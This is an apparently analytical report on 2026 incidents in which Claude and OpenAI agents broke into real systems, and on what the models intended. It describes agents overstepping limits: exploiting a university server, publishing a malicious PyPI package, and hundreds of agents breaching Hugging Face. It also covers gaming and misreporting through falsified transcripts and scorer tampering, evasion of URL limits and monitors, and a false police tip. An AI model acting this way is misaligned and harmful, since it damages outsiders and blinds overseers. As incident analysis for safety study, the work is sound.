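During an evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool. Search Engine Journal reports that the model then found a flaw in the university's software, used it to run commands on the server, and completed its calculations. It ran the commands to finish the calculations, so it ran them purposely in the Model Penal Code's sense. What it believed about permission is a separate element. It may have assumed that public access to the tool included use of the server behind it, or it may have suspected that the university would object and carried on, which would be recklessness. The effort it took to find the flaw makes it harder to believe that the model assumed it had permission, but a statement about permission in its reasoning would be much better evidence.

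Claude Mythos 5 twice got data without paying the fee the public pays. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, one task was to identify the place in a photo, and the model tried to check its guesses against a government property map. It couldn't click through the site as a person would, so it used access tokens it had found to query the map's server directly. In the other case, while working on a statistics task, it used a token that a state agency's dashboard gives to any visitor.

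By Ward and colleagues' test, Mythos 5 intended to get the data but not to deprive the agency of its fee. It would presumably have used the token even if the agency had been certain to lose the fee anyway. If the model had read that the data cost money, it knew the agency would lose the fee. But it could have thought, not unreasonably, that a site that gives every visitor a token is offering the data to everyone.

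The URL shortener case differs because Anthropic set the limit itself. Search Engine Journal explains that the company restricts the length of web addresses in some of its tools to block unwanted actions such as injection attacks, in which hostile text hijacks a model. Several models, including Claude Opus 5, used URL shorteners to get around the restriction. They clearly meant to do so, but a model that sees only a rejected address may take the limit for a technical nuisance. Evading the limit reveals much more about a model if the model knows it is a security measure.

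The false homicide tip looks worse than the other incidents. Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for tips about an unsolved murder. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. The model had no memory of the street, so the content was unlikely to be an honest mistake. This doesn't establish that it meant to deceive anyone, because people also write false things on purpose in novels and training manuals.

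Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive, though it says this reading may change with further analysis. The tip gives this reading some support. It asked the police to get in touch if the information was relevant, but the model left the name and contact fields blank. Someone hoping to mislead detectives would probably have described a suspect, or at least given them a way to follow up. If Anthropic's reading is right, the model was either negligent, because it never considered that a person would read the tip, or reckless, because it considered this and sent the tip anyway. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the model's instructions ruled out submitting anything destructive, which gave it a reason to consider whether a person would read the tip.

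| Case | What the model did purposely | What it missed or disregarded | Likeliest grade for the third column |
|---|---|---|---|
| University server | Ran commands to finish its calculations | The university had not allowed this | Recklessness |
| Paid data | Used a token to get the data | The agency charges for the data | Knowledge, if the model had read about the fee |
| URL shorteners | Got past a length limit | The limit was a security measure | Negligence |
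| Practice form | Submitted a form | The page was real | Negligence |
| Homicide tip | Wrote a false statement | Police might act on it | Negligence or recklessness |

Any of these grades could rise if a transcript showed that the model had noticed what it seems to have missed. There is no sign in any of these cases that the model wanted the harm. The Russian news site The Insider (2026) reports a similar case, in which Anthropic's agents filed 20 visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. All 20 were incomplete, so the agents presumably did not want a visa.

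The US government used harsher language. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI, described the incidents as "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. Fraud normally requires an intention to deceive. The homicide tip could be read that way, though that is not the most likely reading, and it is hard to see how a model intended to deceive when it submitted a form because it had lost the practice copy.

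OpenAI has had similar incidents. Engadget reports that the company confirmed in September that its agents had meddled with US government websites, particularly those of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Insider reports that Transluce, a research lab, recorded a primitive, failed attack on the Education Department's website by agents with a suspected link to OpenAI. Grading these incidents would take some record of what the agents thought the sites were and what they thought they could do there, in addition to which sites they touched.

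### Four break-ins during cybersecurity tests

Such a record exists for four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic analysed them in an alignment assessment in September 2026. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, a standard security test in which the model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a piece of secret information, the flag. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The prompts also didn't state which systems were in scope. Since the exercise called for a break-in, a break-in alone is no evidence of bad intent, which depends on whose system the model thought it was attacking.

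When Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July, it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", as quoted by Forkast. (The harness is the software that runs the test.) In September it conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now attributes the incidents to the configuration error and to two faults in the models: recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify carrying on.

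Claude Opus 4.7's later answers indicate that it had identified the company it was attacking as real. After about 1,800 actions without finding the flag, it came across a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user records and deleted a user's account. Anthropic's researchers later paused the transcript at various points and questioned the model. It described the company as real in 89% of its answers but claimed authorisation in 75%. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation, every answer acknowledged that the model's actions were not permitted.

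The researchers also reran the model from points in the transcript after editing what it had just read, a method they call resampling. Without edits, Opus 4.7 engaged with the real company's site in about 69% of reruns. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed this (67%). Adding a banner saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in most of those reruns the model only read the site. A firm note from the operator cut the rate to zero. The model's behaviour therefore depended on its assumption that it had permission, which it questioned in only 1.5% of reruns.

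An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, which made the exercise impossible. It tried to abort the task, but the command didn't work because of another configuration error, and it tried to give up seven more times. It then broke into an outside party's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise, and read one person's personal information. It considered the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated party in only 1% of its reasoning passages. Anthropic hasn't studied this incident as closely as the others, but the attempts to quit are good evidence against a goal beyond the task, because an agent that wanted access for its own sake would have had little reason to make them.

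An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the test environment shut that machine down on schedule. While looking for it, the model reached the internet and spent a long time testing whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica and that neighbouring machines were targets for other competitors. It then broke into one of them. When it recognised the name of a real company, it declared the company out of scope and stopped.

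This model at least tried to find out whether the internet it was using was real, but it judged the evidence unfairly. Anthropic showed a separate copy of the model each piece of evidence on its own, and the copy took 66% of it as pointing to the real internet. In the incident, the model read only 31% that way. Its belief still affected what it did. The model backed off in every rerun when the researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, and in none when they inserted one that the internet was simulated. When they gave it a way to abandon the task without penalty, the model used it every time within four turns of losing its target.

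The case that worries Anthropic most involves Claude Mythos 5. To reach its fictional target, the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It spent most of the session trying to get an account there. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside machines had already installed it. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of these machines leaked credentials, which the model used to get into the company's live database.

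Early in the session, Mythos 5 remarked that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". In its next passage of reasoning, it noted that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack on the software supply chain, and not okay. It then decided it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated, and continued. Its objection was to uploading to the real PyPI, not to a simulated one. The model therefore understood the rule, but it is unclear how it came to believe that the rule didn't apply.

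Mythos 5 did not reach that view by weighing the evidence. Separate copies of the model that saw each result from the incident in isolation judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated what it saw as real in about 1% of its actions. The researchers also stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged the possibility most often soon after it committed to the upload, in about 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, the figure had fallen close to zero, even though more evidence that the internet was real had accumulated in between.

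The researchers then resampled Mythos 5 with various edits.

| Edit to the transcript | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Hints that the target was real | Said that it might be real in 88% of reruns instead of 11%, but acted outside its sandbox about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
| A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by its original route, though it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns |
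| A reminder of the task's scope, immediately before its next action | Stopped in 90% of reruns |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of reruns |

This pattern fits recklessness better than the other grades. An agent that wanted to harm outsiders, or didn't mind harming them, would have had no reason to stop when it read that the host was live. One that had made an honest mistake would have become more careful as the hints accumulated. Mythos 5 flagged a risk but continued until there was no doubt that the host was live. The reminders also suggest a less flattering explanation for the stops. If an instruction loses more than half its effect in three turns, the model may stop partly because it has just read an instruction to do so, and might soon have started again.

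It is also unclear from some of Mythos 5's answers whether it was being candid. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. When it had admitted some chance of harm and they asked why it was continuing, it went back to saying it was certain there was none in 56% of cases, and stopped or scaled back in 7%. Measurements of its internal state hinted at doubts it didn't express, but Anthropic considers the measurements inconclusive. Anthropic had reported earlier, in the system card published with the model, that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user's benefit, and that its internal states indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive.

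Reasoning that convinces a model can also convince its overseers. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. The effect on monitoring is much the same whether or not the model meant to mislead.

Anthropic found no evidence in the four incidents that the models pursued goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. Except when they were trying to quit, the models kept trying to solve their assigned exercises.

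### When "I thought it was a test" is an excuse

A soldier who fires live rounds in a training exercise because the armourer handed over a magazine marked as blanks has made a mistake but done nothing wrong. The excuse fails if the soldier noticed that the rounds looked live and decided not to think about it, or would have fired even knowing they were live.

The second failure concerns whether the belief affected the act. For the internal research model it plainly did, since changing the belief changed what the model did. This is less clear for Mythos 5. Hints that made it doubt it was in a simulation did not change its behaviour, so the belief may have justified the plan more than guided it. But telling it outright that it was not in a simulation did stop it, which suggests the belief had some effect.

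The other failure is in how the agent came by its belief. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician William Clifford imagined a shipowner who stifles his doubts about an old ship until he sincerely believes it is safe. The ship sinks with everyone aboard. Clifford held the owner guilty of their deaths despite his sincerity, because he had no right to that belief on the evidence he had. The same applies to a model that takes every sign of a real internet as proof of an elaborate simulation. Even if Mythos 5 was sincere, that only rules out knowledge as the grade of fault. The remaining grades are recklessness, if the model was at some point conscious of the risk, and negligence if it was not.

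Even a fair-minded agent usually has some doubt left, and whether the excuse holds then depends on how bad the harm would be. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, it answered 5%, then revised the figure to 1 or 2% when they asked why it was going ahead despite that risk. In the workaround example from the previous section, the forbidden route raised the chance of passing from 0.10 to 0.90. An agent that cares fully about harm, and thinks there is a 5% chance of causing it, should refuse that route only if the harm is more than 16 times as bad as passing is good (0.80 ÷ 0.05). For a trivial harm, then, it is reasonable to go ahead with 95% confidence that no harm will result. Putting malicious code where strangers will install it is surely more than 16 times as bad as finishing an exercise is good, and probably more than the 80 times that a 1% chance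 would require.

In the models' defence, their operator had wrongly told them that they were offline, and they had been trained in an environment where "this is a simulation" was usually true. Anthropic searched the records of Mythos 5's training and found that in about 0.025% of episodes the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the grounds that nothing was real. In one episode, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. It was in fact in a sandbox, and Anthropic suggests that experience like this may bias a model towards the same conclusion whenever it is unsure.

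Inferring "allowed" from "simulated" is still unsafe, because an agent that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can do real damage. Training can apparently weaken the tendency. Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 on more tasks designed to teach limits, such as impossible tasks that reward giving up. That version scored about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had left some early tasks of this kind out of the released model's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake.

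The same confusion makes these incidents hard to reproduce. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise and counted how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 31% and 33%. Every model that did so had said that the situation was fake in some way. This time they were right, so the figures can't show what a model would do if it thought the victims were real. The figures are probably also too high, because the system running the test was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

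"Being in a test" may also be too coarse a description of what a model believes. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how six models respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose or an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. A model in a capture-the-flag exercise has an obvious reason to think the test's purpose is finding the flag, and that belief may explain more of its conduct than the mere belief that nothing is real.

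### A government institute's tests

eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test 122 times in late July 2026 and recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it.

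The institute had given the agents internet access on purpose, which rules out one excuse available in Anthropic's four incidents, that the prompt had misinformed the models. An agent could still have believed that the people it met online were part of the exercise. But if it believed the maintainer was a real person, it intended to deceive that person, because the deception was its means of getting the code accepted. Anthropic's finding that its models did not try to conceal anything covers only its own four incidents. In September, Anthropic said it planned to assess the institute's transcripts separately.

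The test results also include the total number of runs, which company disclosures mostly lack. Ten runs in 122 is about 8%. If the runs were independent, a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 14% would be compatible with that result. The 8% comes from a single challenge with a mixture of models, so it shouldn't be read as the rate for Mythos 5 or for ordinary use. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, but how strongly that counts against it depends on its share of the 122 runs and on how many runs those actions came from, since a single run could contribute several.

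### What case reports leave out

An incident becomes public only if somebody looks for it and then decides to publish it. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs but missed a set of transcripts that included the Opus 4.6 incident from January. It found that incident in August, while gathering material for outside investigators. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million matches, and found no further cases of similar severity.

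The search was impressive, but it covered only one kind of trace, and a Claude model did the second stage. It would have missed an agent that behaved just as recklessly inside a properly sealed environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions some near misses, in which models used badly configured sandboxes without compromising anything outside. Reports rarely describe such cases in full, though they could reveal as much about a model's intentions as a break-in does, since whether anyone gets hurt often depends on the configuration rather than the model.

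Incidents can also go unnoticed for months. Haiku 4.5 sent its homicide tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. The Philadelphia police, whose system had flagged the tip as spam, called the delay "unacceptable". Delay can also make intent harder to investigate, because developers retire models and change the test environments that an investigator would need to rerun a case.

Outsiders can check Anthropic's reading of the Mythos 5 incident because the company released the full transcript, but they have to rely on its summaries for the October cases. Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the four cybersecurity incidents. For an initial term of eight weeks, METR gets wide access to transcripts, including ones from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees, who are allowed to share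 confidential information with it. A second opinion is useful because Anthropic's own view of what the models believed changed between July and September, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

The hardest gap to fill is the lack of a comparison group. The four incidents comprise seven runs, and nobody has published how many other runs gave a model an impossible task and an open connection and ended with the model giving up. Without that number, it is impossible to tell whether the incidents reflect a common disposition or a rare lapse. A single run can also make a model's values look better than they are. The internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company, but when Anthropic reran it from that moment, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts.

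## The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI announced five days later that its own models were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as believing there was "no malicious intent", but he was referring to OpenAI, not the agents.

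Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety research group Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), drew on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. The transcripts included each agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes to itself while reasoning.

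### Impossible tasks and an imaginary check

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, the agent has to exploit a specified software flaw to retrieve a flag from a target machine. The instructions made clear that only the specified flaw counted. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

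Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that in 30% to 40% of them, the named flaw can't be used to reach the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

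Agents that had no allowed way to pass their tasks looked for another way. An internal store of software packages was one of the few things they could all access, and they discovered that they could leave messages for each other in it. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting, and by 13 July about 1,200 had used this message board. They assigned each other work, appointed project owners and eventually signed some messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation.

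The agents soon worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task without breaking into anything. They held these flags back because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym. They concluded from it that the scorer would read each transcript and fail any agent that had not found its flag through the named flaw. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed at once by submitting them.

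Instead, they set out to deceive a check that didn't exist. Some tried to replace their targets with altered copies that could be exploited through the named flaw. Others worked on falsifying transcripts or tampering with the scorer. An agent that had already seen its flag considered itself "poisoned", because it expected the scorer to find the first place the flag appeared in its transcript. Information about the scorer would help with all of this, and agents hoped to find some in records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face.

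On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that had leaked online. Early the next morning it found a way to read files on the company's servers, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own commands there. About 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI reports that they gained administrator-level access to a cluster of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, a large group of agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

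The mistake about the scorer explains why the harm spread so far, but it doesn't excuse the agents. Claude Mythos 5's attack would have hurt nobody if its target had been simulated, as it believed. But if the OpenAI agents had been right about the scorer, cheating would have been harder and no more acceptable. Their belief counts against them, because an agent that expects to fail for using the wrong method knows that the method matters.

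If the agents had known how strict the scorer really was, many would presumably have submitted their flags and received some undeserved passes inside OpenAI. They would have been just as willing to cheat. Their mistake about the scorer made the difference between that outcome and an attack on another company, so the size of the attack is a poor measure of how bad their aims were.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

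At first, the public explanation was that the agents wanted the answers. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* said they hacked into Hugging Face "to steal the answers to a benchmark". Fortune (2026) also said the models were looking for answers, and added that they might not even have considered it cheating.

To study motive, Wijk and colleagues examined the 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour, between about 8 and 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July. They had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and tag every reason for joining that it could detect, so one agent could have several tags.

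| Apparent reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the agent's target machine | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check the tags closely. Even if every tag is right, at least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the two most common tags, so we can't tell from the counts which reason mattered more. GPT-5.6 Sol also picked a main motive for each agent: the scorer for about 60%, and solutions or records for roughly 30%. Wijk and colleagues warn that these motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent might want the record of an earlier run to copy a solution, or to learn how the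 scorer had treated it.

The order of events is better evidence, because it comes close to Ward and colleagues' test, in which an outcome is guaranteed to see whether the agent changes course. By 9 July, two days before the main attack, the agents had a method for producing any flag, yet they carried on, so getting the flag was not enough for them. Some may still have hoped for an example of how to solve their task in the allowed way, but many were already very confident that no such solution existed.

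The companion test would be to guarantee the agents a pass and see whether they still attacked Hugging Face. If they didn't, the pass was all they needed from the attack. Nobody has run this test on the research model, which OpenAI deactivated after the incident.

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day as the investigators, and still wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". In both accounts the agents were trying to pass, but the two accounts suggest different remedies. If the agents were looking for answers, OpenAI could protect the answers better. But these agents already had correct flags and were trying to fool whatever checked how they got them, so that remedy would not have solved the problem. A stricter scorer could give similar agents more reason to falsify their records.

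Many agents had only a vague idea of how the attack would help. The first agent to run commands on Hugging Face's servers knew that another agent had searched some records there and found nothing. It reasoned that other logs "could have novel exploration" even if every earlier attempt had failed, and that it had plenty of budget left. This is closer to searching for anything useful than to carrying out a plan, though in Bratman's terms the agents still broke in intentionally.

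The 66 agents that wanted shared infrastructure or credentials are harder to interpret. Such access was useful for nearly every project on the board, so an agent trying to pass would want it. An agent that had come to value access for its own sake would get the same tag.

None of the seven categories is a wish to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. By Ward and colleagues' definition, the agents intended to get into Hugging Face's systems, because that was their means of learning about the scorer. The harm to the company was a side effect, since the agents would have gone ahead even if the same harm had been certain to happen anyway.

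### What they knew and where they stopped

The transcripts leave little doubt that agents knew they had no permission. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These agents were overreaching, and at least some saw themselves as cheating, contrary to Fortune's early suggestion that they may not have.

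How many agents knew is less certain. Wijk and colleagues had a model check between 10 and 30 transcripts and found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of its task. Even if the sample was 30 transcripts chosen at random, up to 10% of all the agents could have believed this without any of them appearing in it.

Some agents also seem to have treated the message board as an authority. An agent that had just obtained credentials for a cloud service noted that nobody on the board had placed a hold on them, and took this to mean that it was free to find out what they gave access to. A human employee who reasoned this way would be confusing colleagues' consent with the owner's, and it isn't clear that the agents distinguished the two. OpenAI had trained them to cooperate with other agents through an official tool, so they may have taken requests on the board as instructions.

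A few agents held back. One recognised the uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and decided to stay out of the attack. Another had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided on ethical grounds not to use it that way, though it kept using its stolen credentials. A third found that it could send email from a machine the agents had taken over, and considered asking a researcher for access to a private dataset. It asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent, apparently the one that had found the way into Hugging Face's servers, vetoed the email as social engineering, and the third agent complied.

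That veto is evidence that an agent in the middle of a break-in could recognise a limit and rule out a plan because of it. Bratman expects a real commitment to rule out plans in this way. These agents treated "do not trick people by email" as a constraint, but not "stay within the task". A general inability to think about ethics therefore can't explain why the attack went ahead. Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns only rarely changed what agents did.

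The agents best placed to join the attack were the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began. Over 90% of them took part, some perhaps only briefly. This rate is useful because the Anthropic incidents had no count of the agents that could have taken part. But the 533 agents ran on just two models and were reading each other's messages, so they are far from being 533 independent cases. They are also a small part of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, most of which never used the board.

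No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents, less than 0.5%, considered it. One thought that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task, and another noted that there was no user to notify. Neither looked for a way to report, although other agents were getting through several organisations' defences that week. Agents hiding a plot would be expected to stay silent, but so would agents trained to finish tasks and rarely, if ever, rewarded for raising an alarm. Their silence therefore does little to show which explanation is right.

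### Fooling a scorer and fooling people

Agents put major effort into deceiving the scorer. At least 20% of them showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and earlier estimates using looser criteria were around 50%. Agents developed ways to make a transcript show a command and result that differed from what had happened. The investigators found falsified entries in 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All of these entries were small, obvious tests, though tests can be preparation for something larger.

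Whenever Wijk and colleagues saw the agents reason about transcripts, the reasoning was about tricking the automated scorer. The agents also often thought about getting past automated security checks at Hugging Face and OpenAI, usually because a check was blocking their next step. The investigators found no attempt to disguise the chains of thought, in which the agents openly discussed faking evidence. The investigators aren't sure why the agents expected nobody to score that text. Setting aside how far chains of thought can be trusted in general, this openness is some evidence that the agents weren't planning to deceive OpenAI's staff, since agents with such a plan would have more reason to keep it out of a record that staff could read.

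Searches for attempts to deceive people found only a few cases. When asking for access to a dataset, one agent picked the stolen account that looked most established. Another considered keeping a technique off the board, partly to avoid a "service patch", which may have meant a human response. A third submitted a malicious change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and labelled it as temporary diagnostics. Wijk and colleagues describe even the clearest cases as relatively weak. The mislabelled change seems stronger, because Hugging Face's engineers were the people most likely to read the label, and a truthful one would have alerted them.

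The scarcity of such cases is also less reassuring than it seems. An early search for deception missed the falsified transcript entries, which the investigators found only on their third visit, when they searched specifically for tampering. A similar search could have missed careful attempts to mislead people.

OpenAI uses ExploitGym results to decide what safeguards a model needs, so a faked pass would have misled the staff who make that decision. If the agents wanted only the pass, misleading the staff would have been a side effect. The distinction between fooling a scorer and fooling people is therefore relevant to judging the agents' aims, but a developer could end up just as badly misinformed either way.

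The two reports also seem to conflict about the extent of the tampering. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately use. Wijk and colleagues found falsified outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both could be right if the graders and monitors use records other than those transcripts, but neither report establishes whether they do.

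### Agents that gave up their own tasks

The most unusual behaviour in the transcripts was agents risking failure at their own tasks to help others. Several agreed to take down their own targets to test whether one of the altered copies would load instead. If the test failed, the agent had no way to get its target back and would almost certainly fail its task. Others set up alerts that would send the board information about the scorer after their runs had ended, when they could no longer use it themselves. One agent volunteered to try to force a reset of its own machine and did not post again after announcing the experiment.

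Some agents needed persuading. A coordinating agent appointed recruiters to find volunteers, preferably ones with little budget left. One volunteer got permission to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". Another promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off. A different agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that it was poisoned anyway and that the result would "save hundreds". The reluctant agent noted that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness" favoured running the experiment. It seems to have decided to go ahead, but the investigators did not confirm that it did.

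Volunteering makes little sense if these agents were serving only their own scores. It might mean that they had a goal beyond the task, such as the success of the group. But most of the volunteers whose reasoning Wijk and colleagues describe thought they were poisoned, and so had little to lose. Very slight concern for their peers could have been enough to make them volunteer. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent has a 2% chance of passing and can expect to help three others pass by giving it up. It should volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than about 0.7% of its own (0.02 ÷ 3). With a 90% chance of passing, it would have to value another agent's pass at more than 30% of its own.

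One agent with more to lose behaved differently. It had come up with the idea of the alerts, and it prepared a more ambitious version as its deadline approached. It then estimated that the plan might have more than a 20% chance of spoiling its submission and less than a 5% chance of helping, and deleted it. This is only one case, but it suggests that concern for the group mattered less to an agent that believed it could still pass.

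Training could explain much of the rest. OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents, and believes that this behavior carried over to channels OpenAI had never approved. Agents that had learned to accept assignments might also accept dangerous ones. One volunteer said, "We should obey collective," which sounds more like deference than altruism.

Even so, the agents did more for each other than self-interest required. They shared discoveries freely, and the investigators noticed none trying to benefit from the board without contributing. Some called their help altruistic. Only 21 of the 100 agents in the motive analysis had helping peers among their reasons for joining the attack, so it was probably a supporting motive for most of them. This motive still matters to developers, because a safety plan that uses some agents to watch others works only if the watchers are willing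 to report them.

### How far to trust the findings

OpenAI supplied all the evidence. It first provided about 80 transcripts it had selected, then added more when the investigators asked for a broader set. The final collection came from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To check how complete it was, the investigators took 100 messages at random and matched 99 to an agent whose transcript they had. Most transcripts were missing some activity, and the investigators estimate that they saw a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

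The collection covers agents that found the board. It can't show how many others faced an impossible task and simply stopped, or cheated alone.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), far more than three people could read, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, its first summary of the mislabelled code change did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second copy of the model review the case, and it suggested that the first copy might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

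Wijk and colleagues did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have. Bias is probably a bigger concern than lying. If the model tended to interpret the agents' behavior charitably, its reports that they knew they were out of scope are still fairly reliable, but its reports that they rarely tried to deceive people are more doubtful. The quotations are the strongest evidence, but OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought, and the published report paraphrases the rest.

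The investigators also couldn't question the research model or rerun it from points in its transcripts, the way Anthropic did with its own models. Without such experiments, the chain of thought can show what an agent wrote before it acted, but not whether the agent would have acted differently with different beliefs.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. It did not pay the investigators but gave them free use of its models, which they estimate was worth about $400,000. They acknowledge considering whether a harsh report would discourage other companies from allowing outside investigations, and say this influenced some of their decisions about wording and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

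### Which questions about intent it answers

For most of the agents it covers, the investigation answers three of the four questions about intent. The agents knew they were acting on Hugging Face's real systems, and they generally knew this was not allowed. They broke in to get a pass, and the harm to Hugging Face was a by-product. This last answer depends more on GPT-5.6 Sol's tags than the other two do. Together, the three answers amount to task-level intent.

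It remains an open question whether the agents also had a goal beyond the task. Under the terms of the investigation, Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. Studying these questions would be the most likely way to find such a goal, since it should reappear in unrelated tasks and persist when circumstances change.

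In its partial account of the training, OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a hidden piece of software, found an unintended way to read the original, and copied it. Another agent had to make a social media post show a particular time. It had no legitimate way to set the time, so it gave itself control of the machine to do it. Training rewarded both, and this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May, when one agent couldn't find a file and wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

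This history can explain the July attack without a hidden goal. A model that has often earned rewards by getting around obstacles, and sometimes by asking other agents for help, would probably do both when its task was impossible. But agents had also already cooperated in quite different tasks, which is one sign of a goal beyond the task. At this stage, a trained habit and a lasting goal can look alike. The account also comes from OpenAI itself, and the outside investigators did not check it.

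After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises outside systems while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, giving the model the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product reduced the rate of these compromises to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI had already shut down the main research model, so the test presumably used a different one. An agent pursuing its own goal should be harder to redirect than that, unless it behaves well because the new instructions suggest closer supervision.

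On 13 July, the last day the investigation covered, agents gained administrator access to the package store. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure whether or how the agents used it. The access would have made it easy to load the altered targets that agents had been trying to plant for days, so gaining it is consistent with an attempt to pass.

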